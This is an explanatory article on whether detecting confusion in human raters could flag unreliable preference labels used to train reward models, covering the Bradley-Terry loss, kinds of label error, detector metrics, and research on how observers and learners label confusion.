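# Detecting confusion in human raters, and whether it can flag unreliable preference labels for reward models

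## Preference labels, reward models and unreliable ratings

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called *raters*, to compare their models' responses. Each comparison produces a *preference label*, a record of which of two responses the rater chose. Developers use many of these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores new responses, and they use the scores to train a chatbot or to select among its outputs. Raters do not always understand the responses they compare. Researchers who study learning and dialogue have spent two decades working on ways to detect confusion from observers' notes, people's own reports, faces, voices and gaze. The same methods might identify labels that raters gave without understanding the responses.

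A rater who has never programmed might compare two responses to a prompt asking why quicksort, a common sorting method, can be slow on a list that is already in order. Response A explains that some versions compare every other item with the first, so each pass over an ordered list splits off only one item. Response B wrongly claims that the computer must first undo the existing order. The rater can follow B but not A, and the form gives her no way to report this, so she picks B. The dataset then contains the prompt, the two responses and a vote for B, just as it would if an expert had read both closely and preferred B.

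In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on contractors who evaluate Google's Gemini model. The contractors had been free to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Google then reportedly told GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm involved, that contractors should stop skipping specialist prompts, rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that raters also judge style and format. The episode therefore concerns product evaluation and may not involve any reward model. A *confusion flag* would be a mark similar to the contractors' note, attached to a preference label to show that the rater was probably confused when giving it.

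### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference labels and train the reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

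In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built an early reward model trained on preference labels for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers left every "unable to compare" pair out of the data. That option was a kind of self-reported confusion flag, though a rater might choose it for other reasons.

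Lambert describes later interfaces that use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before they train the reward model, so a hesitant vote and an emphatic one can end up identical.

People still produce preference labels. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. The summary is some evidence that a contractor understood the question, but no evidence that they followed the answers. Many preference labels now come from language models acting as judges, but according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

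To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains its reward models this way. If the reward model gives the two responses the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

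Training consists of adjusting the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For one label, the quantity to minimise is the loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose that the reward model scores the correct quicksort answer one point above the wrong one. A rater who chooses the correct answer produces a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and a rater who chooses the wrong one produces a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The two losses always differ by the gap between the scores, so a flipped label adds the most loss where the gap is widest. At a gap of 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. During training, each label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. At a gap of 1, that probability is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the flipped one, so one flipped label shifts the scores about 2.7 times as much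 as one correct label. The damage to a finished reward model, however, depends on how many labels are flipped and whether they err in the same direction.

### Four reasons why labels differ

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that everybody's choices reflect one set of scores plus some chance variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that real labels also reflect factors such as ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values, but defends the formula as giving a simple loss. *Unreliable labels* are those that the same rater would not repeat, or would reverse on understanding the responses. When looking for them, it helps to distinguish slips, systematic bias, honest differences of taste and guesses made without understanding, since a confusion flag is meant to catch only the guesses.

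A slip happens when a rater who could judge the pair well clicks the wrong button or skims. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a likely case from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. A chatbot repeated the user's prompt back, and the same person scored this non-answer 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The researchers attribute the 47 to careless reading, which can happen without the rater feeling confused.

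A rater who guesses knows or half knows that the choice has no basis, but in the labels a guess can look much like any other error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that replaces people with simulated raters, represents a slip by flipping the preferred choice with a small probability, and a rater who doesn't understand the comparison by a coin toss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, because people keep making errors even when one option is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues gave no source for the 10%, and estimates the share from data instead.

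Preference labels alone cannot distinguish guessing from accidental slips. Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. A rater who guesses on a share g of comparisons chooses A with probability (1 − g)P + g/2. A rater who never guesses but slips with probability s chooses A with probability (1 − s)P + s(1 − P). These are equal when s is half of g, so guessing on 10% of comparisons produces the same pattern of choices as slipping on 5%. An analyst might still separate them if the guesses cluster on hard prompts or particular raters, which seems likely, but only with data on who rated what. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets often have timestamps, only sometimes have rater identities, and usually have nothing on the rater's state. A confusion flag would add information about that state.

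Detecting confusion would not catch everyone who chooses at random. One contractor told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they paid "zero attention to the results" and either chose randomly or picked the worst output on purpose. On camera, this person would presumably look bored rather than confused.

Systematic bias pushes labels in one direction. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including preferences for longer responses, certain formatting and responses that agree with the user. Raters who understand everything can have these biases, but confused raters still have to choose and can always fall back on length or a confident tone, so their guesses are often biased too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the effect of systematic bias for distressed raters. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in an altered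 state, and that state shifts the probability of choosing one kind of response by d, the probability across the whole dataset shifts by f × d. With their illustrative figures of 20% and 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions averages out independent random errors but does not reduce this shift. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and nobody has measured these quantities for distress in preference raters. The same calculation would apply to confusion if confused raters lean in the same direction as one another.

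Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three could understand a pair of responses completely, disagree about which is better, and give the same labels again a month later. Such labels are not unreliable in the sense used here, and deleting them would remove real information about what people want. However, they fit the formula poorly because it allows only one set of scores for all raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters; raters must rank three or more responses to reveal it.

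Inconsistent ratings do not by themselves show that a rater is confused. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater would have understood the greeting, but it gave them nothing to have a preference about. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. The sample is small, the classification rests on the researchers' own reading of the content, and the scores are for single responses, not choices between two. Still, a repeat test that flagged these raters would be detecting indifference, and a confusion detector should not flag them.

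### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, someone must first decide which raters were confused, and people disagree about that. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would give, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two observers watch the same 100 clips of raters at work and each marks 10 as confused. They both mark 4 of the clips and both leave 84 unmarked, so they agree on 88. But two people marking 10 clips each at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

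The other measures concern a detector's output. Suppose raters gave 1,000 labels and were confused for 100 of them, and a detector flags 250 of the labels.

| | Rater confused | Rater not confused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are confused, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of confused cases that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unconfused cases that it flags by mistake, here 180 of 900, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 of 250, or only 28%. Precision is low because there are nine times as many unconfused cases as confused ones, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. With the same sensitivity and false-positive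 rate but a base rate of 30%, precision would rise to 60%.

Most detectors output a score, and the user chooses a cut-off. *AUC* summarises performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector scores a random confused case above a random unconfused one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two confused raters score 0.8 and 0.4, and three unconfused raters score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The confused rater has the higher score in five of the six confused-unconfused pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a good AUC can still have poor precision where confusion is rare.

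### Three links from signal to wrong label

Even an excellent confusion detector would not by itself detect bad labels. A rater's frown points to a wrong label only if the frown indicates confusion, the confusion accompanies a failure to understand, and that failure leads to a wrong label.

The link from *signal to confusion* can fail. The quicksort rater may frown because the screen is too bright or because she is concentrating, and she may be completely confused without showing it on her face.

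*Confusion* here means the feeling of meeting something that does not fit, or that one cannot integrate with what one knows. *Comprehension failure* means not understanding the material. Either can occur without the other, so confusion is an imperfect sign of comprehension failure. The rater might puzzle over Response A for half a minute, then reread it and understand it, in which case she was confused but her label is fine. Or she might read the wrong explanation in Response B, find it clear and believe it. She has then misunderstood quicksort without feeling confused, and a detector of confusion will miss the error.

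The last link, from comprehension failure to a wrong label, does not hold when a confused rater picks the better response anyway. She may choose it because it looks more expert, or she may guess at random and be right half the time.

The losses at the three links multiply. Of the 250 flags in the table, 70 fall on confused raters. If 60% of those raters still do not understand when they choose, 42 labels remain, and if all 42 are random choices, about 21 are wrong. That is roughly one wrong label for every twelve flags, plus any slips among the other flagged labels. The 60%, the random choices and the counts in the table are all assumptions. A real estimate needs a measured value for each link, from raters doing this work.

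## What confusion is, and how it differs from not understanding

According to the leading psychological account, people become confused when they notice that something does not fit. This helps explain why confusion and comprehension failure can each occur without the other.

### A clash that the person notices

D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, regard confusion as the feeling that accompanies *cognitive disequilibrium*, an idea that goes back to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. People enter this state when new information contradicts their beliefs or they cannot fit it into what they already know. In one example, a person who believes that heavy objects fall faster watches a simulation in which an elephant and a pebble fall from a skyscraper and land at the same time. The person's attention moves to the discrepancy and their arousal rises. They may feel surprise first,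 and then confusion if they cannot make sense of what they saw.

D'Mello and Graesser propose a lower threshold, below which a person does not notice the clash and feels no confusion, and an upper one, above which the person is bewildered. They give no values for either. Arguel, Lockyer and colleagues, in *Inside Out*, add that the thresholds differ between people, depending on factors such as prior knowledge, motivation and confidence. The quicksort rater may find nothing odd in the wrong explanation because she has no beliefs about sorting for it to contradict.

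Confusion may also depend on how people monitor their own understanding. Pachman, Arguel and Lockyer, in *Learners' confusion*, used fourteen case studies to ask whether learners' confusion comes from this monitoring or from mistaken prior knowledge. If monitoring matters, two raters who know equally little could react quite differently to the same error.

According to the psychologist Paul Silvia, confusion depends on two *appraisals*, or judgements a person makes about a situation. People feel confused when they judge that something is new and that they can't understand it, and interested when they judge that it is new and that they can. D'Mello and Graesser report an experiment in which people found unfamiliar poems interesting if they were given the background needed to understand them, and confusing if they weren't. Because appraisals are a person's own judgements, a rater who wrongly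 thinks she understands a new explanation should, on Silvia's account, feel interested rather than confused.

### The dispute over whether confusion is an emotion

Rozin and Cohen argued in 2003 that confusion is an emotion. According to Blum, Dieckmann and Unfried (2020), they had watched people's faces in everyday settings and found that confusion was one of the most common expressions that mainly involve the eyebrows. Other psychologists replied that confusion is an affective state but not an emotion, and an earlier writer had classed it as a "cognitive feeling".

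Confusion is hard to classify partly because researchers do not agree on what an emotion is. Carroll Izard asked 37 leading specialists and drew six features from their answers. Emotions involve partly dedicated brain circuits, prepare the body for action, have a distinct feeling, show in expression, arise from appraisals, and may include the person's interpretation of their own feelings. D'Mello and Graesser think there is a good case that confusion has four of these: the brain activity, the feeling, the expression and the appraisals. They concede that no brain circuit is likely to serve confusion alone, find too little research on the body's response, and call their classification tentative.

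For anyone building a detector, two features of confusion matter more than what it is called. If confusion feels distinct, raters may be able to report it, and if it has an expression, an observer or a camera may be able to see it.

### How experimenters make people confused

How often confusion arises naturally varies widely. In twelve datasets that Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues assembled for *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, confusion made up 0.7% of the average student's observations in ordinary elementary classes and 52% in one group using software that teaches scatter plots. Many experimenters therefore induce confusion instead of waiting for it. Confusion among raters could vary just as widely with prompt difficulty.

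One way to induce confusion is to have people diagnose a faulty device. In *Confusion and its dynamics during device comprehension with breakdown scenarios* (2014), D'Mello and Graesser had people study illustrated texts about everyday devices such as toasters and doorbells. On some trials, participants then read about a fault, such as a doorbell that gives a short ding and falls silent, and had to diagnose it. On control trials, they only studied the text. Participants reported significantly more confusion after the trials with a fault.

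A second method comes closer to what preference raters do. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues asked learners to find flaws in descriptions of research studies while talking with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. On some trials the characters disagreed, with one or both of them wrong, and the learner had to decide whose opinion had more scientific merit. On control trials they agreed and made no errors. The researchers measured confusion by having learners report it during the task, judge their own feelings afterwards from videos of their faces and screens, and answer questions right after each disagreement. Confusion was significantly higher when the characters disagreed.

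The learners were somewhat reluctant to admit that they were confused, and their answers to the questions revealed more than their self-reports did. Raters' self-reports may likewise miss some confusion. A wrong or inconsistent answer is evidence that someone did not understand the material, but that person may not have felt confused. Researchers who count such answers as confusion have therefore partly assumed the link between confusion and error that a confusion flag depends on.

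False feedback can also cause confusion. When a computer tutor told learners that their correct answers were wrong, they reported more confusion and took longer to respond than learners who received accurate feedback. Experimenters can also withhold necessary information, as in the poem study, or present too much at once. Li, Kelleher and Ross have used such methods in conversations between people and an avatar.

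### What happens once confusion begins

D'Mello and Graesser's model describes two main paths out of confusion. Learners who resolve the discrepancy return to engagement, meaning absorption in the task. Those who keep failing to resolve it become frustrated, and if the frustration persists, they become bored and give up.

The device experiment offers some support for the distinction between resolved and lasting confusion. Participants watched videos of their own faces and rated their confusion continuously, second by second. In some people, confusion rose, peaked, held for a while and then declined. In others, it rose slowly and never peaked. People whose confusion declined, having at least partly resolved it, did significantly better on a later comprehension test.

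The step from confusion to frustration is much less secure. Researchers have mostly tested it with a statistic called L, which compares how often one state follows another with how often it occurs overall:

L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next)).

Suppose that frustration makes up 10% of all next states, but 28% of the states that come directly after confusion. L is then (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.20. L would be 0 if frustration were just as common after confusion as it is overall, so researchers take any value reliably above 0 to mean that frustration tends to follow confusion.

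D'Mello and Graesser, however, had removed repeats from their data, so that "confused, confused, frustrated" became "confused, frustrated". Karumbaiah and colleagues showed that this makes 0 the wrong baseline for L. Without repeats, confusion can never follow confusion. With four equally common states, a third of the steps out of confusion would therefore lead to frustration by chance, although frustration makes up only a quarter of next states. L would be (1/3 − 1/4) / (3/4), or 0.11. One of the original studies had reported an L of 0.060 for the step from confusion to frustration, which is above 0 but below the 0.11 expected by chance.

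Karumbaiah and colleagues then re-analysed the twelve datasets, mostly classroom observations from the United States and the Philippines, using the new baseline. Confusion was followed by frustration more often than chance in three datasets and less often in five, with no difference in three and no usable value in the twelfth. In the pooled results, this transition was less common than chance. Confusion was followed by a return to engagement more often than chance in one dataset and less often in three, with no difference in eight and no significant effect overall.

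The new baseline also has a weakness, because it assumes all four states are equally common even though engagement was far more common than frustration in most of these datasets. Suppose learners are engaged 70% of the time, confused 15%, bored 10% and frustrated 5%, and each observation is independent of the last. With repeats removed, 5.9% of the steps out of confusion lead to frustration, but frustration makes up 10% of next states overall. L would then be about −0.05 by chance, and a value of 0.060 would support the model. The claim that frustration follows confusion less often than chance is therefore doubtful.

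Among 61 high-school students in the Philippines who used the scatter-plot software, observers recorded confusion 1,406 times and frustration 13 times. Confusion there usually did not lead to frustration that an observer could see. A system that flagged labels only when raters looked frustrated might therefore miss nearly all of the confusion.

*Exploring Confusion and Frustration as Non-linear Dynamical Systems*, by Cloude, Munshi and colleagues, cites a review of 39 studies as showing that the step from confusion to frustration is rare. But that review, *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* (2022), also by Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, covers how emotions relate to learning outcomes, and it excluded papers that looked only at how emotions relate to one another. The evidence on the step to frustration comes from the twelve datasets.

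### When confused people learn more

In the experiments with disagreeing characters, learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more from those trials than from the control trials, while learners who were not confused learned about the same from both. The advantage appeared on multiple-choice tests and on tasks in which learners had to find flaws in quite different studies. Similarly, in the false-feedback experiment, learners who received false feedback gained more than those who received accurate feedback, but only if they reported that the false feedback had confused them.

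These results do not prove that confusion caused the learning. The experimenters controlled who met a contradiction, but not who became confused by it. Attentive learners may be more likely both to notice a contradiction and to remember the material. D'Mello and Graesser credit the thinking people do to resolve their confusion, not the feeling itself.

How confusion is induced also seems to matter. In *Not all confusion is productive*, Sullins, Console and colleagues randomly assigned students to a lecture-style control or to a recorded physics lesson with one of three added tasks. One group had to explain why a described situation, such as waves on two joined strings, did not behave as expected. Another answered conceptual questions, and a third worked through a calculation. On a 13-question test, the explanation group improved by 2.55 points, the conceptual-question group by 1.32, the calculation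 group by 0.80 and the control group by 0.82. Neither the conceptual-question group nor the calculation group improved significantly more than the control group.

This is weak evidence. The researchers excluded students whose attention had wandered, which left about 100 of the original 178. The comparison across all four groups gave p = 0.07 only because they halved the usual p-value, and they chose to compare the best group with the control after seeing the averages. The study also compared teaching methods, not confused learners with unconfused ones.

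The 2022 review found 20 studies that related confusion to learning outcomes. Five reported a positive relationship, two reported a negative one, seven found none, and six found results that varied with the conditions. Seven of the eight studies with any negative result took place in classrooms. Karumbaiah and colleagues suggest that confusion in a short laboratory task may resolve quickly or have few consequences, whereas in a classroom it can persist.

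The review includes a study of novice programmers by Lee and colleagues, in which the relationship between confusion and learning depended on how long the confusion lasted. They divided records of students' work into 20-second clips. Confusion followed by at least two clips without confusion counted as resolved, and was associated with better learning. Confusion that lasted at least three clips counted as prolonged, and was associated with worse learning. But Lee and colleagues coded students as confused when they made repeated errors, so the study may have measured failure to understand more than the feeling of confusion.

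Learners in the experiments also had help that raters often lack. Sullins and colleagues let students struggle for about four minutes and then gave them the answer, and the animated characters eventually corrected all their false statements. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, ran two more experiments with contradicting characters and found that learners' effort affected whether they resolved their confusion, and that they learned when the task gave them a chance to stop and think. A rater with a quota and no answer key may have no time to think and get no correction.

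### Confused raters and mistaken raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that removes the negative numbers from a list. Response A deletes each negative number while looping through the list, and explains every line in plain words. Response B uses one dense line of code to copy the non-negative numbers into a new list.

Response A has a bug. When it deletes a number, the later numbers move forward one place, so the loop skips the next one. Given the list −1, −2, 3, it deletes −1, skips −2 and returns −2, 3. Response B is correct. Four raters might judge the pair as follows.

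| | Understood the responses | Did not understand the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | She tries Response A on −1, −2, 3 and cannot see why −2 survives. After a minute she works out that the loop skipped it. She picks B. | He cannot follow the dense line in Response B and does not know whether it works. He picks A because he can at least read it. |
| Not confused | An experienced programmer, she recognises the bug in Response A at once. She picks B. | He reads Response A, finds the explanation clear and never suspects a bug. He picks A. |

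A perfect confusion detector would flag the two raters in the top row. Deleting their labels would remove one correct vote and one wrong one. The correct vote may be the most reliable of the four, since that rater ran the program in her head and found the bug. The detector would not flag the man who missed the bug, because for him the discrepancy never crossed the lower threshold, so his vote would stay in the dataset.

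A better method might flag only confusion that persists when the rater chooses. If so, it would not flag the label from the woman who worked out the bug. Arguel and colleagues think it is impossible to tell productive from unproductive confusion while it is happening, but suggest that its duration and intensity might predict the outcome. With a preference label, the developer can wait until the rater has chosen, then check whether the signs of confusion had faded.

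Even then, fading confusion does not show that the rater understood. In D'Mello and Graesser's model, people can also stop feeling confused when they turn their attention elsewhere or settle on a wrong explanation. The man who could not follow Response B might look calm once he had decided to ignore it. Asking him what each program returns for −1, −2, 3 would test his understanding more directly.

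## How observers and learners label confusion, and how far they agree

Computers learn to detect confusion from examples that people have labelled. The labels come either from an observer or from the person whose confusion is being judged, and these two sources often disagree. If an observer mistakes concentration for confusion, a detector trained on those labels will learn the same mistake, and a test against the same observer's labels will count the mistake as correct.

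### Labels from observers

Many observers work from video. Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, showed judges video of a learner's face alongside a recording of the screen. The video stopped every 20 seconds, and at each stop the judge chose from boredom, confusion, flow (absorption in the task), frustration, delight, surprise and neutral. Judges could also stop the video between these points if they noticed a feeling.

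The researchers defined confusion for the judges as "a noticeable lack of understanding". This definition does not separate feeling confused from failing to understand, so a judge following it could mark "confusion" when a learner calmly typed a wrong answer.

Some researchers give observers more freedom. The trained judges in *Interaction with an edu-game* marked every emotion they saw in each 20-second interval instead of choosing one. For *Towards Understanding Confusion and Affective States Under Communication Failures*, Kim, Garlapati and colleagues (2022) recorded 25 people talking to a voice assistant. Three annotators marked a segment wherever they saw an expression and chose the label they thought fitted best. They produced 2,004 segments and labelled 730 of them "confused". When no label had a majority, the researchers kept the more experienced annotator's choice, so some final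 labels are one person's opinion.

Observers also differ in training. Some are peers of the people they watch and have only a list of definitions to prepare them, while others have learned the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into numbered muscle movements. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), 20 people took a short screening test and then labeled how engaging they found gameplay videos. Trained annotators were more reliable than even the best untrained crowdworkers, and the test predicted with 80% accuracy whether an annotator would be reliable. The study concerned engagement, but a developer hiring people to label confusion could screen them in a similar way.

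Classroom researchers often label pupils live, usually with the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP). The *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, by Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, sets out the full method, and Columbia University's *BROMP* dates its first use to 2004. As *Says Who?* (Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024) describes it, an observer goes round the class in a fixed order, so that the most expressive pupils do not get the most attention. The observer uses a phone or tablet app to record the first state they see in each pupil. They have up to 20 seconds to interpret it from context, and in practice they enter a code every 3 to 20 seconds. They skip pupils who are clearly upset about something social rather than the software.

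A BROMP observer must reach a kappa above 0.6 with their trainer to be certified. This threshold ensures that observers apply the codes in much the same way, but not that the codes match what pupils feel. For a new country, two local observers and one of the protocol's developers work out a suitable coding scheme. The observers then check their agreement with each other, not with someone certified in the United States. Companies that hire raters in several countries would face the same problem, since a face that looks puzzled to an observer in one country may not look puzzled to an observer in another.

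Observers can also label confusion continuously by moving a control up and down while the video plays. The learners in D'Mello and Graesser's device experiment rated their own faces this way. The curve could show whether a rater's confusion had faded by the time they chose, though it lags slightly behind the face because the observer has to notice a change before moving the control.

### Labels from the person concerned

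In the *emote-aloud* method, the most immediate form of self-report, people say what they are feeling as they work. *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments* (McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which seven college students did this while using a computer tutor. The researchers had listed and defined the emotions beforehand. The students made 215 reports, about 31 each. Of these, 91% named confusion, frustration, boredom, curiosity or "eureka", and the other 9% named a basic emotion such as anger or disgust. The method depends on people choosing to speak, so silence might mean that a student was not confused or was too confused to talk and think at once.

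In a second method, learners work without interruption, then watch a recording of their face and screen and label what they felt. D'Mello and Graesser report that this produced about 100 judgements per learner in a 32-minute session, far more than most people would give aloud. But learners have to remember what they felt, and seeing themselves frown may influence their answers. Zambrano and colleagues also note that Afzal and Robinson had to abandon the procedure because their students were so uncomfortable labelling videos of themselves.

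Software can instead ask learners how they feel during the task. Zambrano and colleagues studied pupils playing a science mystery game called *Crystal Island*, in which a character texted them from time to time to ask how they were feeling. Learners can then report what they feel at that moment, but each question interrupts their work, and there is some evidence that asking people about their feelings changes what they feel next.

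The simplest method is to ask people to rate their own confusion after a task. In a second study with ten people, Kim and colleagues did this after each task, using a scale from 1 (not confused at all) to 5 (extremely confused). Ratings averaged 2.93 after tasks participants had failed three times and 1.67 after tasks they had completed. This suggests that the ratings track difficulty, although people who have just failed may also remember being more confused than they were.

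The format of the question can affect how much confusion people report. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to pick their main feeling from a separate list, which did not include confusion. Among the 54 reports with a confusion rating of 4 or 5, the main feeling was frustration in 14, uncertainty or apprehension in 11, irritation in 10, and being focused or thoughtful in 8. A form that lists both "confused" and "frustrated" but allows only one answer would undercount confusion if people who felt both mostly chose "frustrated". A separate scale for confusion avoids this problem.

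The main argument for self-report is that only the person has direct access to their own feelings. But to report confusion, people must notice it, recognise it as confusion and be willing to say so. Some give whatever answer gets them past the question fastest, and others want to look competent. Asking raters how confident they are in a preference would not solve this, because a rater can be sure which response is better while finding part of it confusing.

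### Four views of the same 28 learners

Graesser and colleagues compared several kinds of labeller on the same recordings. Twenty-eight undergraduates at the University of Memphis spent 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a computer tutor that asks hard questions and helps students towards an answer through typed conversation. The topics were computer hardware, the internet and operating systems.

Each session received four sets of labels. The learner labelled their own recording straight after the session. A week later another participant, who had studied the same topic with AutoTutor, labelled it as a peer. Two research assistants extensively trained in the Facial Action Coding System and in tutoring dialogue each labelled all 28 sessions. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of label sets.

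| Pair | All points | 20-second stops | Moments the labellers chose to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and judge 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Peer and judge 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Judge 1 and judge 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

These kappas are low. At the 20-second stops, neutral made up 37% of the labels, confusion 21%, flow 19% and boredom 17%. If every labeller used the labels at those average rates, two people labelling at random would agree about 25% of the time. A kappa of 0.06 would then mean agreement at about 29% of the stops, and the trained judges' 0.31, the highest of any pair, would mean agreement at about 48%. The kappas cover all seven labels together, so agreement on confusion alone could be higher or lower.

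Peers did badly even though they had recently been through the same lesson. Graesser and colleagues conclude that training improves accuracy, because the trained judges matched the learners' own reports modestly better than the peers did. The judges agreed with each other far more than with the learners, as one would expect if training teaches people to read faces alike but not necessarily correctly. For example, two judges who have both learned to treat a lowered brow as confusion will wrongly agree that a learner frowning in concentration is confused.

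The much higher kappa of 0.71 depends on which moments the judges labelled. Judges stop a video when an expression is obvious, and confusion made up 38% of the labels at these moments, averaged over all four labellers. To test how much this mattered, McDaniel and colleagues asked both trained judges to label all 1,133 moments that a learner, peer or judge had chosen to mark. The judges agreed on 64% of them, and kappa fell to 0.49.

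Flagging confusion would require a decision about every preference label, even when the rater's face showed nothing unusual. Raters submit their choices when they finish reading, not when their expressions are clearest, so agreement would probably be closer to 0.31 than to 0.71. Observers might agree more if they watched each comparison from start to finish and gave it one confusion label, but the AutoTutor study did not test this.

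### What happens when observers see only a short clip

The AutoTutor judges could see the screen, what the learner had typed, the tutor's replies and how the learner's face had looked ten minutes earlier. A detector that analyses a few seconds of video has none of this context. In *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard (2009) used the AutoTutor recordings to test how well people do without that context.

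The researchers picked ten of the 28 sessions at random and kept only the points on which the two trained judges agreed. They cut an 8-second clip around each point and showed the clips in random order to three new coders, who labelled them with the same seven states. The new coders' agreement with the judges' labels had kappas of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.38. They recognised delight more than 80% of the time, but agreement was lowest for frustration and confusion. The new coders agreed slightly more with each other, with pairwise kappas from 0.31 to 0.46.

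The coders gave the same label as the judges on 38%, 39% and 50% of clips. Hoque and colleagues call this agreement "less than chance" because they put chance at 51%, based only on how often each state occurred among the judges' labels. Kappa also accounts for how often each coder used each label. The published kappas are positive and imply that chance agreement was only about 15% to 19%, so by that standard the coders did better than chance, though not by much.

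The paper contrasts these results with the agreement of 0.71 between the judges, who saw the whole session. But 0.71 is the AutoTutor figure for only the moments the judges chose to mark. Over all points their kappa was 0.36, about the same as the best of the new coders. These similar kappas don't show that context makes no difference, because the clips came only from points where both judges had independently given the same label. Those clips should have been the easiest in the recordings, and the new coders still missed half or more of them.

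Missing context may not explain all of the drop, because the new coders may also have lacked the judges' training in facial coding and tutoring dialogue. Hoque and colleagues do not report whether they had it. A cleaner experiment would show the same moments to equally trained people, half of whom would also see the rest of the session.

When Kim and colleagues reviewed their own clips without sound or any information about the task, they also found some "confused" clips hard to tell from irritated, frustrated, anxious or focused ones. Their annotators struggled with differences in people's resting faces, since someone with naturally low brows can look puzzled even at rest. Kim and colleagues came to regard confusion as something an observer infers from other emotions, their order and the situation, rather than as an emotion with its own distinct look.

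Context can make confusion labels less useful for finding unreliable preference labels, because an observer may mark "confusion" after seeing a learner give a wrong answer. Part of any measured link between confusion and error would then come from how the confusion was labeled. With preference labels, the observer may not know which answer is wrong. An observer who doesn't understand quicksort would know only that the quicksort rater read two explanations and picked the second.

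### Pupils and classroom observers

In the AutoTutor study, everyone labelled the same recordings. Zambrano and colleagues instead compared self-reports with live observations for 124 middle-school pupils who played *Crystal Island* in science lessons over two days. Pupils answered in-game texts by choosing focused, happy, bored, confused, frustrated or nervous. Two certified BROMP observers coded the class using the standard equivalents of these labels, except "nervous".

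Pupils reported confusion in 62 of the 463 self-reports that the researchers tabulated (13.4%), and observers coded it in 113 of 1,716 observations (6.6%). The two sources differed more on other states. Observers coded 82% of their observations as concentration, whereas pupils called themselves focused in only 29% of reports and bored in 32%.

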